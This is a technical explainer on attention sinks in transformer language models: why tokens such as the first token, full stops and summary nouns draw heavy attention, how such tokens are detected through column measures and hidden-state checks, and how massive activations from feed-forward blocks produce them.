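# High-Attention Tokens in the Middle of a Sequence: How Transformers Come to Attend to Them and What They Do to Predictions

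## Attention weights and the tokens that stand out

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. In each layer, every token draws information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportions called attention weights. These weights are very uneven. The first token usually receives the largest share, and most later tokens receive little, but an occasional full stop, line break, digit or ordinary noun receives many times as much as its neighbours.

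High attention alone doesn't show that a token is important, because a token that receives it sometimes matters and sometimes passes on almost nothing. Understanding how both can happen requires some detail about how attention works.

### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, with 512 numbers per token and six layers in each half of the network. Most language models today use only the decoder, the half that generates text, in a much larger form.

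Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token take in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block (also "MLP") then transforms each token's vector separately, without access to the others. Both parts add their output to the hidden state and leave what was there in the sum. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

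where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes. After twenty such additions, the hidden state at a full stop may have rather little to do with full stops.

The model predicts the next token using only the final token's hidden state after the last layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism that moves information between tokens. So a token in the middle of the text can affect the prediction only if the final token attends to it or to another token that already carries information from it.

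### What one attention head computes

Attention runs in several heads side by side in each layer (eight in the original design), and each head has its own learned matrices. From the hidden state $x_i$ of token $i$, a head computes three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Each token has a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys are used only for matching, while the value is what the token passes on. Because separate matrices produce the key and the value, a token can have a key that matches nearly every query and a value close to zero.

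The head scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of the query of one and the key of the other, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$ to keep long vectors from producing extreme scores:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A token may attend to itself and to earlier tokens, never to later ones. Otherwise the model could look up, during training, the very token it has to predict. The causal mask enforces this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. A softmax function then converts the remaining scores into weights, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

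$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{w \le i} e^{s_{iw}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, and adds the product to the hidden state of token $i$.

The scores so far don't depend on a token's position, so the model needs a position encoding. One option is to add a vector for the token's index to its initial vector. The added vector can be a fixed pattern of sines and cosines or learned, and Vaswani and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. Many later models, including LLaMA and Mistral, use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's index, so that position affects the score through the distance between the two tokens.

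Softmax makes every attention weight positive, and the weights from one token to the tokens it attends to sum to exactly 1. The full weight must therefore be distributed even when no earlier token is a good match, and the exponential in softmax makes it easy for one token to receive most of it. For example, if a token can attend to 1,000 tokens with identical scores, each gets a weight of 0.001. Raising one of those scores by 7 increases that token's weight to 0.52.

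The weights of a head form a matrix, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives. Here is an invented example for a short text, with a BOS token (the beginning-of-sequence marker that many models place before every text) at the front:

| | BOS | The | cat | slept | . | It | purred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BOS** | 1.00 | | | | | | |
| **The** | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | | |
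| **cat** | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | | |
| **slept** | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | |
| **.** | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | | |
| **It** | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | |
| **purred** | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The mask leaves the upper right empty, and each row sums to 1. Each column shows the attention one token receives. The two tokens after the full stop give it 0.40 and 0.42, an average of 0.41, while "cat" gets an average of 0.11 from the tokens after it. In a plot of a text with thousands of tokens, where darker cells mean larger weights, a column like the full stop's appears as a vertical stripe that starts at the token's own row and runs to the bottom. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attention sinks by this vertical pattern. Each stripe is specific to one head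 in one layer, though, and the next head may not have one.

### The first token

The best-known stripe is at the far left. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found it while trying to run models on texts longer than their training texts. To save memory, they stored the keys and values of only the most recent 1,024 tokens. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B then had a perplexity of 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token; a value of 5 is about as good as a guess among five equally likely candidates.) When they kept the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

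Those four tokens had no special relevance to the text the model was predicting tens of thousands of tokens later. But attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B showed that, above the bottom two layers, the heads attended heavily to the start of the text regardless of which tokens were there. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful, and that the initial tokens are the easiest to train for this role because almost every later token can attend to them. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention went to the BOS token.

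The sum-to-one rule does not seem to be the only cause of the sink, since relaxing it does not remove the sink from every head. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, relax the rule by adding one learned number per head to the softmax. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that this number takes up part of the total, so a head can in effect attend to no token at all. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the same device in another model. The learned number absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token still drew a substantial share in several others, and the final design left the device out.

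Before researchers found heavy attention to the first token, they had already seen heads in BERT, an older model without a causal mask, attend heavily to separator tokens and full stops, as MIT HAN Lab recounts. Every token in BERT can attend to every other, so being visible to more tokens cannot explain the attention that separators and full stops receive.

### Three kinds of token in the middle

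A mid-sequence token is any token after the fixed opening tokens, which are the BOS token and any chat template, the standard text that chat models put around a user's message. The template counts as part of the opening because its tokens can behave just like BOS. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, Wong and colleagues found that the two template tokens after BOS became sinks at the same layer as BOS and stayed sinks for as long. A mid-sequence token can be the sixth word of a message or come thousands of tokens later. The same study found sinks at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 that had looked like ordinary tokens up to layer 22.

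One kind of high-attention token in the middle of a sequence is the **sink**. Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B a prompt that opens by announcing multiple-choice questions about machine learning. From layer 3 onward, most of the attention, averaged over heads, went to the starting token and the first full stop, and the full stop drew more attention than the words about machine learning. In this model, the sinks are the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Both carry massive activations, which are single values in the hidden state around a thousand or more times the median.

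The **summary token** can look just as uninformative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They traced the task to nine attention heads. Some of these heads pick up the positive sentiment at "incredible" and "enjoyed" and write it into the hidden state of the second "movie". Other heads, working at the final token, then draw on that "movie" as well as on the two original words. The noun is neutral by itself, but its hidden state now contains a summary of the review. Commas and full stops can also act as summary tokens. The causal mask may explain why, since the full stop at the end of a sentence is the first token that can attend to the whole sentence.

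Some tokens stand out because **later text needs their content**. For example, a long document may give an access code on its third page and end with a question asking for it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified heads that attend to the relevant token and copy it into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates the criterion, counting a head as retrieving when the token it weights most is also the token the model is generating. This attention can be brief. The code may receive almost no attention for forty pages and then nearly all of it for a few tokens, which leaves a dark spot in its column rather than a stripe. Whole sentences can play the same role. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found heads that concentrate attention from later text on a few sentences in a model's written-out reasoning about a problem.

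A single token can belong to more than one kind. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) note in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* that earlier work had described punctuation both as an attention sink and as a memory aid. Both descriptions can be true, because one head may direct spare attention to a full stop while another reads a summary from it. The importance of punctuation also varies between models. When Chauhan and colleagues intervened on punctuation tokens, they found that the tokens were both necessary and sufficient for preserving performance in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

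This makes it risky to label a token by its appearance. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that gets high attention but contributes little relative to that attention. The definition is sensible, but a comma's lack of dictionary meaning does not show that it contributes little. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that articles, commas and other minor words carry a surprising amount of context, and that deleting them lowers scores on a general knowledge exam and a long-text reasoning test. The deletion result is weaker evidence than it sounds, since text without commas and articles is odd, and a model may do worse on it for that reason alone.

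### Why a token draws attention, and whether it matters

Research on these tokens addresses two questions that must be answered separately: why a given token receives so much attention, and whether that attention changes what the model predicts.

The formula for a head's output shows why. Token $j$ contributes its attention weight times its value vector, $a_{ij} v_j$, and attention received measures only the weight. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.1, which is twice as long.

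A token can also have a large influence on the output even when its content matters little. Influence is how much the model's output changes when someone changes a token or what it passes on. By that measure, the first four tokens in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues had enormous influence, regardless of their content. This is partly because softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1. If a sink holds 0.8 of a head's attention and someone removes it, every other weight in the row becomes five times as large, so the output changes drastically even if the sink supplied no information.

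A token can draw attention because of its content or its position. Position is where the token is, counted either from the start of the text or from the token attending to it. Content is which token it is and what it means in the surrounding text. The hidden state of a full stop depends on everything before it, so full stops after two different sentences have different content.

Xiao and colleagues tried to separate position from content at the start of the text by replacing the first four tokens with line breaks. This changed the content but kept the position, and perplexity was 5.60, close to the original 5.40. They concluded that position mattered more than meaning. Position and content are harder to separate in the middle of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink there is the first full stop or line break, wherever it falls, so a fixed index cannot identify it. The token's identity is not enough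 either, because later full stops in the same text lack the massive activations. The first one differs from these in that no other came before it, which is a fact about its context and therefore part of its content.

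## How high-attention tokens in the middle are detected

A stripe in one attention map is easy to see, but a single text produces 1,024 maps in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Researchers therefore reduce each column of the attention matrix to a number, set a threshold, and flag tokens whose number exceeds it, or they look for unusual hidden states instead. How they summarize the column matters a lot for tokens in the middle, because the causal mask favors tokens near the start of the text regardless of what the model has learned.

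### Measuring a column

The simplest measure is the total attention a token receives in one head:

$$R_j = \sum_{i=j}^{T} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is again the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. The sum includes the weight that token $j$ gives to itself. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) divides this sum by $T$ and calls the result column mass. This doesn't change how tokens rank within one text.

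H2O, a 2023 method for generating text with less memory, stored the keys and values of only the most recent tokens and the "heavy hitters", the tokens that had received the most total attention so far. This total favors early tokens because they have longer to accumulate attention. If a head spread its attention evenly over a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would receive a total of 7.49 and the 500th only 0.69, even though every token able to attend to both gave them equal weight.

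An obvious correction is to divide by the number of tokens that can attend to token $j$:

$$\bar{R}_j = \frac{R_j}{T-j+1}$$

Wong and colleagues use this average as their sink score, computing it for each head and then averaging over the heads of a layer. This score removes only part of the advantage. Suppose a text has six tokens, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. Token 1 gives itself a weight of 1, token 2 gives 1/2 each to tokens 1 and 2, and so on up to token 6, which gives 1/6 to each of the six. Token 4 then receives a total of 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.617.

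| Token | Total received | Tokens able to attend to it | Average received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.450 | 6 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 1.450 | 5 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 4 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.617 | 3 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.367 | 2 | 0.183 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |

Token 1 has twice the average of token 4, even though no token in this example stands out. The first few rows divide their attention among very few tokens, so their weights are large, and only early tokens can receive them. The effect persists in longer texts. With 1,000 tokens and uniform attention, the first token's average is more than five times that of the 500th.

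Dividing by what the token would receive under uniform attention removes the advantage completely in this case. That expected total is

$$E_j = \sum_{i=j}^{T} \frac{1}{i}$$

and the ratio $R_j / E_j$ equals 1 for all six tokens. A ratio of 3 means that the token receives three times as much as it would if the head had no preferences.

The correction makes a visible difference in the earlier invented example, "The cat slept. It purred", with a BOS token at the front:

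| Token | Total received | Average received | Expected total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 4.75 | 0.68 | 2.59 | 1.83 |
| The | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.21 |
| cat | 0.53 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| slept | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| . | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.90 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| purred | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The BOS token receives about five times as much total attention as the full stop, and about twice as much average attention. Relative to uniform attention, the full stop receives slightly more than the BOS token.

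The ratio also helps when comparing texts of different lengths. Kim and colleagues trained a small model without a BOS token on texts of about 8,000 tokens. When they lengthened the test texts from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the first token's column mass fell from 0.015 to 0.008, while the mass of the strongest columns stayed at 0.058. They took this as a sign that sinks in longer texts are less confined to the first token. But uniform attention would also have roughly halved the first token's mass, from 0.0022 to 0.0012, so the first token stayed at about seven times its uniform share. Their conclusion still holds because the strongest columns kept their mass, which uniform attention would have halved.

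The ratio is itself biased towards late tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token can't exceed a ratio of 134 even if it receives all the attention, while token 900 could reach about 950. Heads that attend only to nearby tokens make this worse. If every token gives all its attention to the token just before it, token 900 receives a total of 1 against an expected 0.11, so its ratio is above 9 even though there is no stripe.

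Such cases can be detected by measuring the fraction of later tokens that give token $j$ more than an equal share of their attention. With a causal mask, an equal share for token $i$ is $1/i$. In the example, only one of the 100 tokens after token 900 gives it more than an equal share, while a token with a real stripe gets more than that from most later tokens. *ASAP* (2026) uses a strict version of this measure in a theoretical argument, where a sink must receive more than $1/N$ from each of the $N$ tokens.

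### Setting a threshold

None of these numbers says how much attention is enough to make a token a sink. Su and colleagues give a rule that compares a token's total with the mean total $\mu$:

$$R_j > \tau \mu$$

Each of the $T$ rows sums to 1, so the $T$ totals add up to $T$ and their mean is 1 for every model. The rule therefore requires a total above $\tau$. Su and colleagues mention 1,000 as a value for $\tau$ and attribute it to earlier work by An and colleagues on outliers in language models.

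Applying that value to a single head as the formula is written excludes almost every token. The total attention a token receives can't exceed the number of tokens able to attend to it, so there can be no sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, or among the last 1,000 tokens of a longer text. A token halfway through a text of 4,096 tokens would need an average weight of 0.49 from the tokens that can attend to it. A factor of 1,000 is reasonable for massive activations but far too strict for most studies of attention received.

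*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) set the factor at 5 and found many sinks beyond the first token, including full stops, colons and line breaks. Tokens near the start of a text pass this threshold more easily. In a text of 83 tokens, the first token passes it even when attention is uniform, whereas token 42 must receive about seven times its uniform share.

Other rules compare tokens with each other. For one analysis, Kim and colleagues averaged the attention matrix over heads and selected up to eight tokens whose column mass was at least half the largest. This suited their study of the columns that dominate a layer's output, but it is a poor way to search for sinks in the middle. It would miss the full stop in the example above, whose column mass is a fifth of the BOS token's. The rule also selects at least one token in every case, even when attention is uniform.

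*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) instead requires the average attention a token receives to exceed the average for all other tokens by a fixed margin. Diffusion language models fill in a whole text over several steps without a causal mask, so every token can attend to every other and the raw averages are comparable. In a model with a causal mask, the same margin would again favour early tokens.

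The most widely used measure counts heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compute the average $\bar{R}_j$ in every head $h$ of every layer $l$, and then take the share of heads in which it exceeds a fixed weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left(\bar{R}_j^{(l,h)} > \varepsilon\right)$$

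$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.3 and 100 texts of 64 tokens each, the first token is a sink by this measure in 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that 0.3 has no theoretical basis. They tried several values and chose one that was strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text. Longer texts tend to produce lower rates, especially when $\varepsilon$ is larger, so models need to be compared on texts of the same length. Still, 0.3 has become something of a convention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a kind of model without ordinary attention, by computing an equivalent matrix for each channel.

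Gu and colleagues chose this threshold with the first token in mind, and it is harder for tokens in the middle to reach. In a 64-token text with uniform attention, the first token receives an average of 0.074 and token 33 receives 0.021. The threshold of 0.3 is four times the uniform average for the first token but fourteen times for token 33. A search for mid-sequence sinks should therefore include lower thresholds, especially because Wong and colleagues found that secondary sinks draw less attention than the BOS sink.

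### Detectors that use hidden states

Attention matrices take up a lot of memory. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head has about 50 million attention weights. Hidden states are much smaller, with one vector per token in each layer, and the hidden states of sinks are often very unusual.

The first check is the length of a token's hidden-state vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Wong and colleagues identified sinks in the written-out reasoning of three models by thresholding attention weights, then found that the sinks' hidden states were at least ten times as long as those of an average token. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025), which deals with models that process both images and text, describes a narrower check for large values in a few specified dimensions of the hidden state. This check requires knowing which dimensions matter in the model being examined.

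A long hidden state is a sign of a sink, but its length doesn't produce the attention by itself. The model rescales each hidden state before computing its query and key, so making the hidden state ten times as long doesn't make the scores ten times as high. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key was unusually short. The token received high attention because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

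A second detector therefore compares directions. Wong and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and that of the BOS token in the same layer:

$$\cos(h_t, h_{\text{BOS}}) = \frac{h_t \cdot h_{\text{BOS}}}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{BOS}} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a token's vector and the BOS token's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A token counts as a sink when this similarity exceeds 0.95. With this threshold, secondary sinks appeared in some model families but not in others. The comparison makes sense only in layers where the BOS token has become a sink. In earlier layers, a high similarity shows only that a token resembles a BOS token that is not yet a sink.

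Two hidden states can have a cosine similarity above 0.95 even if they share only one large component. Suppose the rest of each vector is orthogonal to that component and to the rest of the other vector. If each of these remaining parts is $r$ times as long as the shared component, the cosine is $1/(1+r^2)$, which stays above 0.95 as long as $r$ is below 0.23. The detector can therefore establish that a token resembles the BOS sink, but not that the token carries no information about the text.

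Hidden states and attention weights can identify different tokens as sinks. Gu and colleagues gave several models a text made of one random token repeated. The first token's sink rate dropped to 0% in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They proved that in models with rotary encodings, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical hidden states. All the copies had massive activations, so they shared the attention and none received enough to count as a sink. A detector based on vector length would flag every token in this text, while one based on the sink rate would flag none.

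Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, show a milder form of the same disagreement. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) counts a patch as a sink if the image's summary token attends to the patch at least as much as to itself. Some patches whose hidden states have extremely large norms don't meet this condition. Others develop such hidden states only after the existing sinks are masked. A detector finds the tokens that are sinks in one particular run, and other tokens may be able to take their place.

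### Where detection fails

Averaging over heads can hide a high-attention token. If a layer has 32 heads and a token receives an average weight of 0.6 in one of them and 0.01 in the other 31, its average for the layer is only 0.03. The token could be a strong sink in that one head, or the source that a specialised head reads from, but the layer average would not reveal either. *Surgery* (2026) reports large differences between heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct, where the sink is strong in the first head of layer 32 and weak in the first head of layer 1.

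Late tokens cause a different problem because few tokens can attend to them. The average for the last token in a text is just one weight, the one it gives to itself, and the average for the token before it includes only two. A single large weight can therefore make a late token look like a sink. To compare sinks at different places in a text, Kim and colleagues divided by the number of tokens that could attend to each candidate and considered only candidates with at least $T/8$ later tokens. This cutoff is sensible, but in a prompt of 8,000 tokens it excludes the last 1,000, which may contain the user's question.

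A result from one prompt may not hold for another, and the repeated-token text is an extreme example. For the first token, ordinary variation between texts seems to matter little, since Gu and colleagues found almost the same sink rate across 17 types of text. But high-attention tokens in the middle can change position from text to text. If the first full stop is token 9 in one text and token 30 in the next, averaging column 9 over many texts will hide the attention it receives. Averaging over the same kind of token instead of the same index avoids this.

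Similarity to BOS is also the wrong test for summary tokens. The second "movie" in the film review example doesn't need to resemble the BOS token to serve as a summary token, so a search based only on similarity would probably miss it.

Column measures can also miss tokens that hold a needed fact. For example, if five of the 5,000 tokens after an access code give it a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it almost none, its average weight is about 0.001. Taking the largest weight in the column would find it, but many tokens receive one large weight from a neighbour, so this measure produces many false candidates unless it leaves out nearby tokens.

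### A detection procedure

The procedure below combines these measures for a model with a causal mask. Its numbers are reasonable starting points and have no deeper justification.

1. Choose 100 ordinary texts and cut them all to 512 tokens. Keep the BOS token and any chat template that the model normally uses, and note where these opening tokens end.
2. Run the model and save the attention weights of every head and the hidden states of every layer. Some fast implementations of attention never store the weights, so this may require a slower one.
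3. Take each mid-sequence token with at least 64 later tokens. In each head separately, compute its average $\bar{R}_j$, its ratio $R_j/E_j$, and the share of later tokens that give it more than $1/i$ of their attention.
4. List the tokens whose average exceeds 0.3 in at least one head, then repeat with 0.2 and 0.1. Use the ratio to rank them, and keep those that receive more than an equal share from at least half of the later tokens. Record the layers and heads in which each one qualifies.
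5. Search separately for brief attention by finding the largest weight each token receives from any token more than 16 places later. Keep this list apart from the first.
6. For every token on either list, compute the length of its hidden state and its similarity to BOS, layer by layer. A long vector and a similarity above 0.95 suggest a sink of the BOS type. Treat the others as candidates for summary tokens or needed facts.
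7. Group the results by token and context, for example "first line break" or "digit after an equals sign", and check whether the same groups appear in a second set of 100 texts.

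## How a token in the middle becomes an attention sink

In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop draws a lot of attention from layer 3 onward. After the first layer, the values in its hidden state are still about as large as those of its neighbours. The feed-forward block of layer 2 then writes a few huge values into the hidden state, and later layers leave them in place. Normalisation turns this hidden state into a nearly fixed vector, which produces a key that most queries match.

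### The feed-forward block writes a few huge values

In LLaMA and many similar models, the feed-forward block takes a normalised copy $\tilde h$ of a token's hidden state and computes

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the input into a longer list of numbers. The block applies the function SiLU to the list from $W_{\text{gate}}$, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushing large negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the products back into a vector of the original length.

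The multiplication makes huge outputs possible. If one part of the input feeds both lists, doubling it doubles both factors and quadruples their product. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked this out for LLaMA2-7B. (They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who described massive activations in 2024.) For each dimension $k$ that carries a massive activation, they found that the output is roughly

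$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a trigger direction that is nearly the same for all these dimensions. A token whose input points along $s$ therefore gets huge values in all of them at once, always in about the same proportions. A token whose input is at right angles to $s$ gets almost nothing.

This derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in six models and found it approximately true only in LLaMA2-7B, where the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23.

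Mao and colleagues propose that a single entry of the block's input controls the process. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is entry 894. For the first token of a random sequence, its value was 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, the output had massive activations if the largest value was in entry 894, but not if it was in either of two other entries they tried. They also proved that as one entry $x$ grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. This result keeps the squaring without the assumption about SiLU.

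Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that entry 894 alone determines whether a token becomes an attention sink. They set the first token's entry to a range of values and measured the average attention the token received in the next layer. It stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 up, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. A strongly negative value can apparently block the process, but a large positive one isn't necessary, so the rest of the input must be able to trigger it too.

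Very few weights produce the huge values. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that these values first appear inside the feed-forward block, in the products that $W_{\text{down}}$ receives. They fed in a BOS token, picked out the largest products, and called the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produced them massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, these rows are in layer 2 of 32, and the top five from each matrix together contain 40,960 weights, or about 0.0005% of the model.

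When Oh and colleagues set these rows to zero, mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they kept only these rows and zeroed the rest of both matrices, accuracy was still 71.0%. They concluded that training concentrates on the massive weights. That conclusion is stronger than the result requires, because the rest of the two matrices serves only one layer, while the massive weights produce values that persist through nearly all the later ones. Larger models can also lose more accuracy from the second change. Keeping only the top five rows lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%.

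### Normalisation fixes the direction

The residual connection carries these values forward by adding each layer's output to the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in the dimensions with massive activations, the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. The massive activations therefore stay nearly constant (from layer 2 to layer 30 in LLaMA2-7B). Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

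In the layers between, the rescaling before attention divides each of the $d$ entries by their root mean square:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

The model then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which this example leaves out. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries: one is 2,600, one is 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2. These are roughly the sizes in LLaMA2-7B. The squares add up to 6,760,000 + 2,250,000 + 164, or about 9,010,000. Dividing by 4,096 gives 2,200, and the square root is 46.9.

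| Entry | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,600 | 55.4 |
| Second largest | 1,500 | 32.0 |
| Each of the other 4,094 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

In an ordinary token whose entries are all about 0.2, the root mean square is also 0.2, so dividing by it makes each entry about 1. The two massive activations make every other entry about 235 times smaller than normal after normalization. Any information about the text in those entries is still in the hidden state, but it has almost no effect on the token's query, key and value in these layers.

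Two tokens with massive activations therefore look almost identical after normalisation. In the example, the vector of the 4,094 small entries is 0.0043 times as long as the vector of the two large ones. If two tokens have the same large entries and unrelated small ones, their cosine similarity is still 0.99998. Real values vary somewhat more. Over 100 texts in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the largest value had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, and the next had a mean of −1,507 and a standard deviation of 83. So the first full stop can have nearly the same normalised state as the starting token.

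### A fixed key that most queries match

A head multiplies the normalised hidden state by $W_K$ to get the token's key. With the numbers above, this gives approximately

$$k \approx 55.4\,w_1 + 32.0\,w_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the columns of $W_K$ for the two large entries. Both are fixed once training ends, so the head computes nearly the same key whatever the text is. Rotary encodings still rotate this key according to the token's position.

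A fixed key attracts attention only if queries match it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted queries and keys for a head with a sink and a head without one. In the head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens were closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In the other head, they were about equally far from both. This explains why the same full stop can receive most of the attention in one head and very little in another.

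The difference in attention scores between a sink and other tokens can be modest. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Because softmax is exponential, such a gap can still give the sink most of a head's attention.

The match between a query and a sink's key can depend mostly on one dimension of the key. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that process several kinds of input, setting only the largest dimension of the sinks' keys to zero removed most of the attention to the sinks. Sinks also seem to form more easily when keys have more dimensions, perhaps because there is more room to separate the sink's key from the others. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different head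 sizes, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per key to 46.0% with 128.

### Where massive activations appeared in earlier models

Sun and colleagues mapped massive activations in 2024, using 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. Besides being far above the median, a value had to exceed 100 to count as massive. The tokens that carried such values differed between models:

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Tokens with massive activations |
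|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | Starting token only |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | Starting token and the first full stop or line break |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | Starting token, delimiters, and words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 and MPT followed the same pattern as LLaMA2-13B. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 were closer to Mixtral. In LLaMA2-70B, digits such as "2" had massive activations only in certain contexts, like dates. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the three LLaMA2 models fall into three different groups. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models need to be checked separately.

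Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can store a constant at full stops and words like "of" with little loss, because these tokens carry little meaning of their own. This may explain why models learn to use such tokens, but it doesn't explain how a model selects one particular full stop while processing a text.

### What sets off the process

A token develops massive activations only if its input to the feed-forward block is near the trigger direction. The first token meets this condition easily because it can attend only to itself, which makes its attention output a fixed linear function of its own vector. In the seven LLaMA and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens developed massive activations when placed first.

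Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how a feed-forward block could detect an unmixed output. They assume that all value vectors have length 1 and that any two of them have an average dot product of $\alpha^2$. If a token attends to others with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

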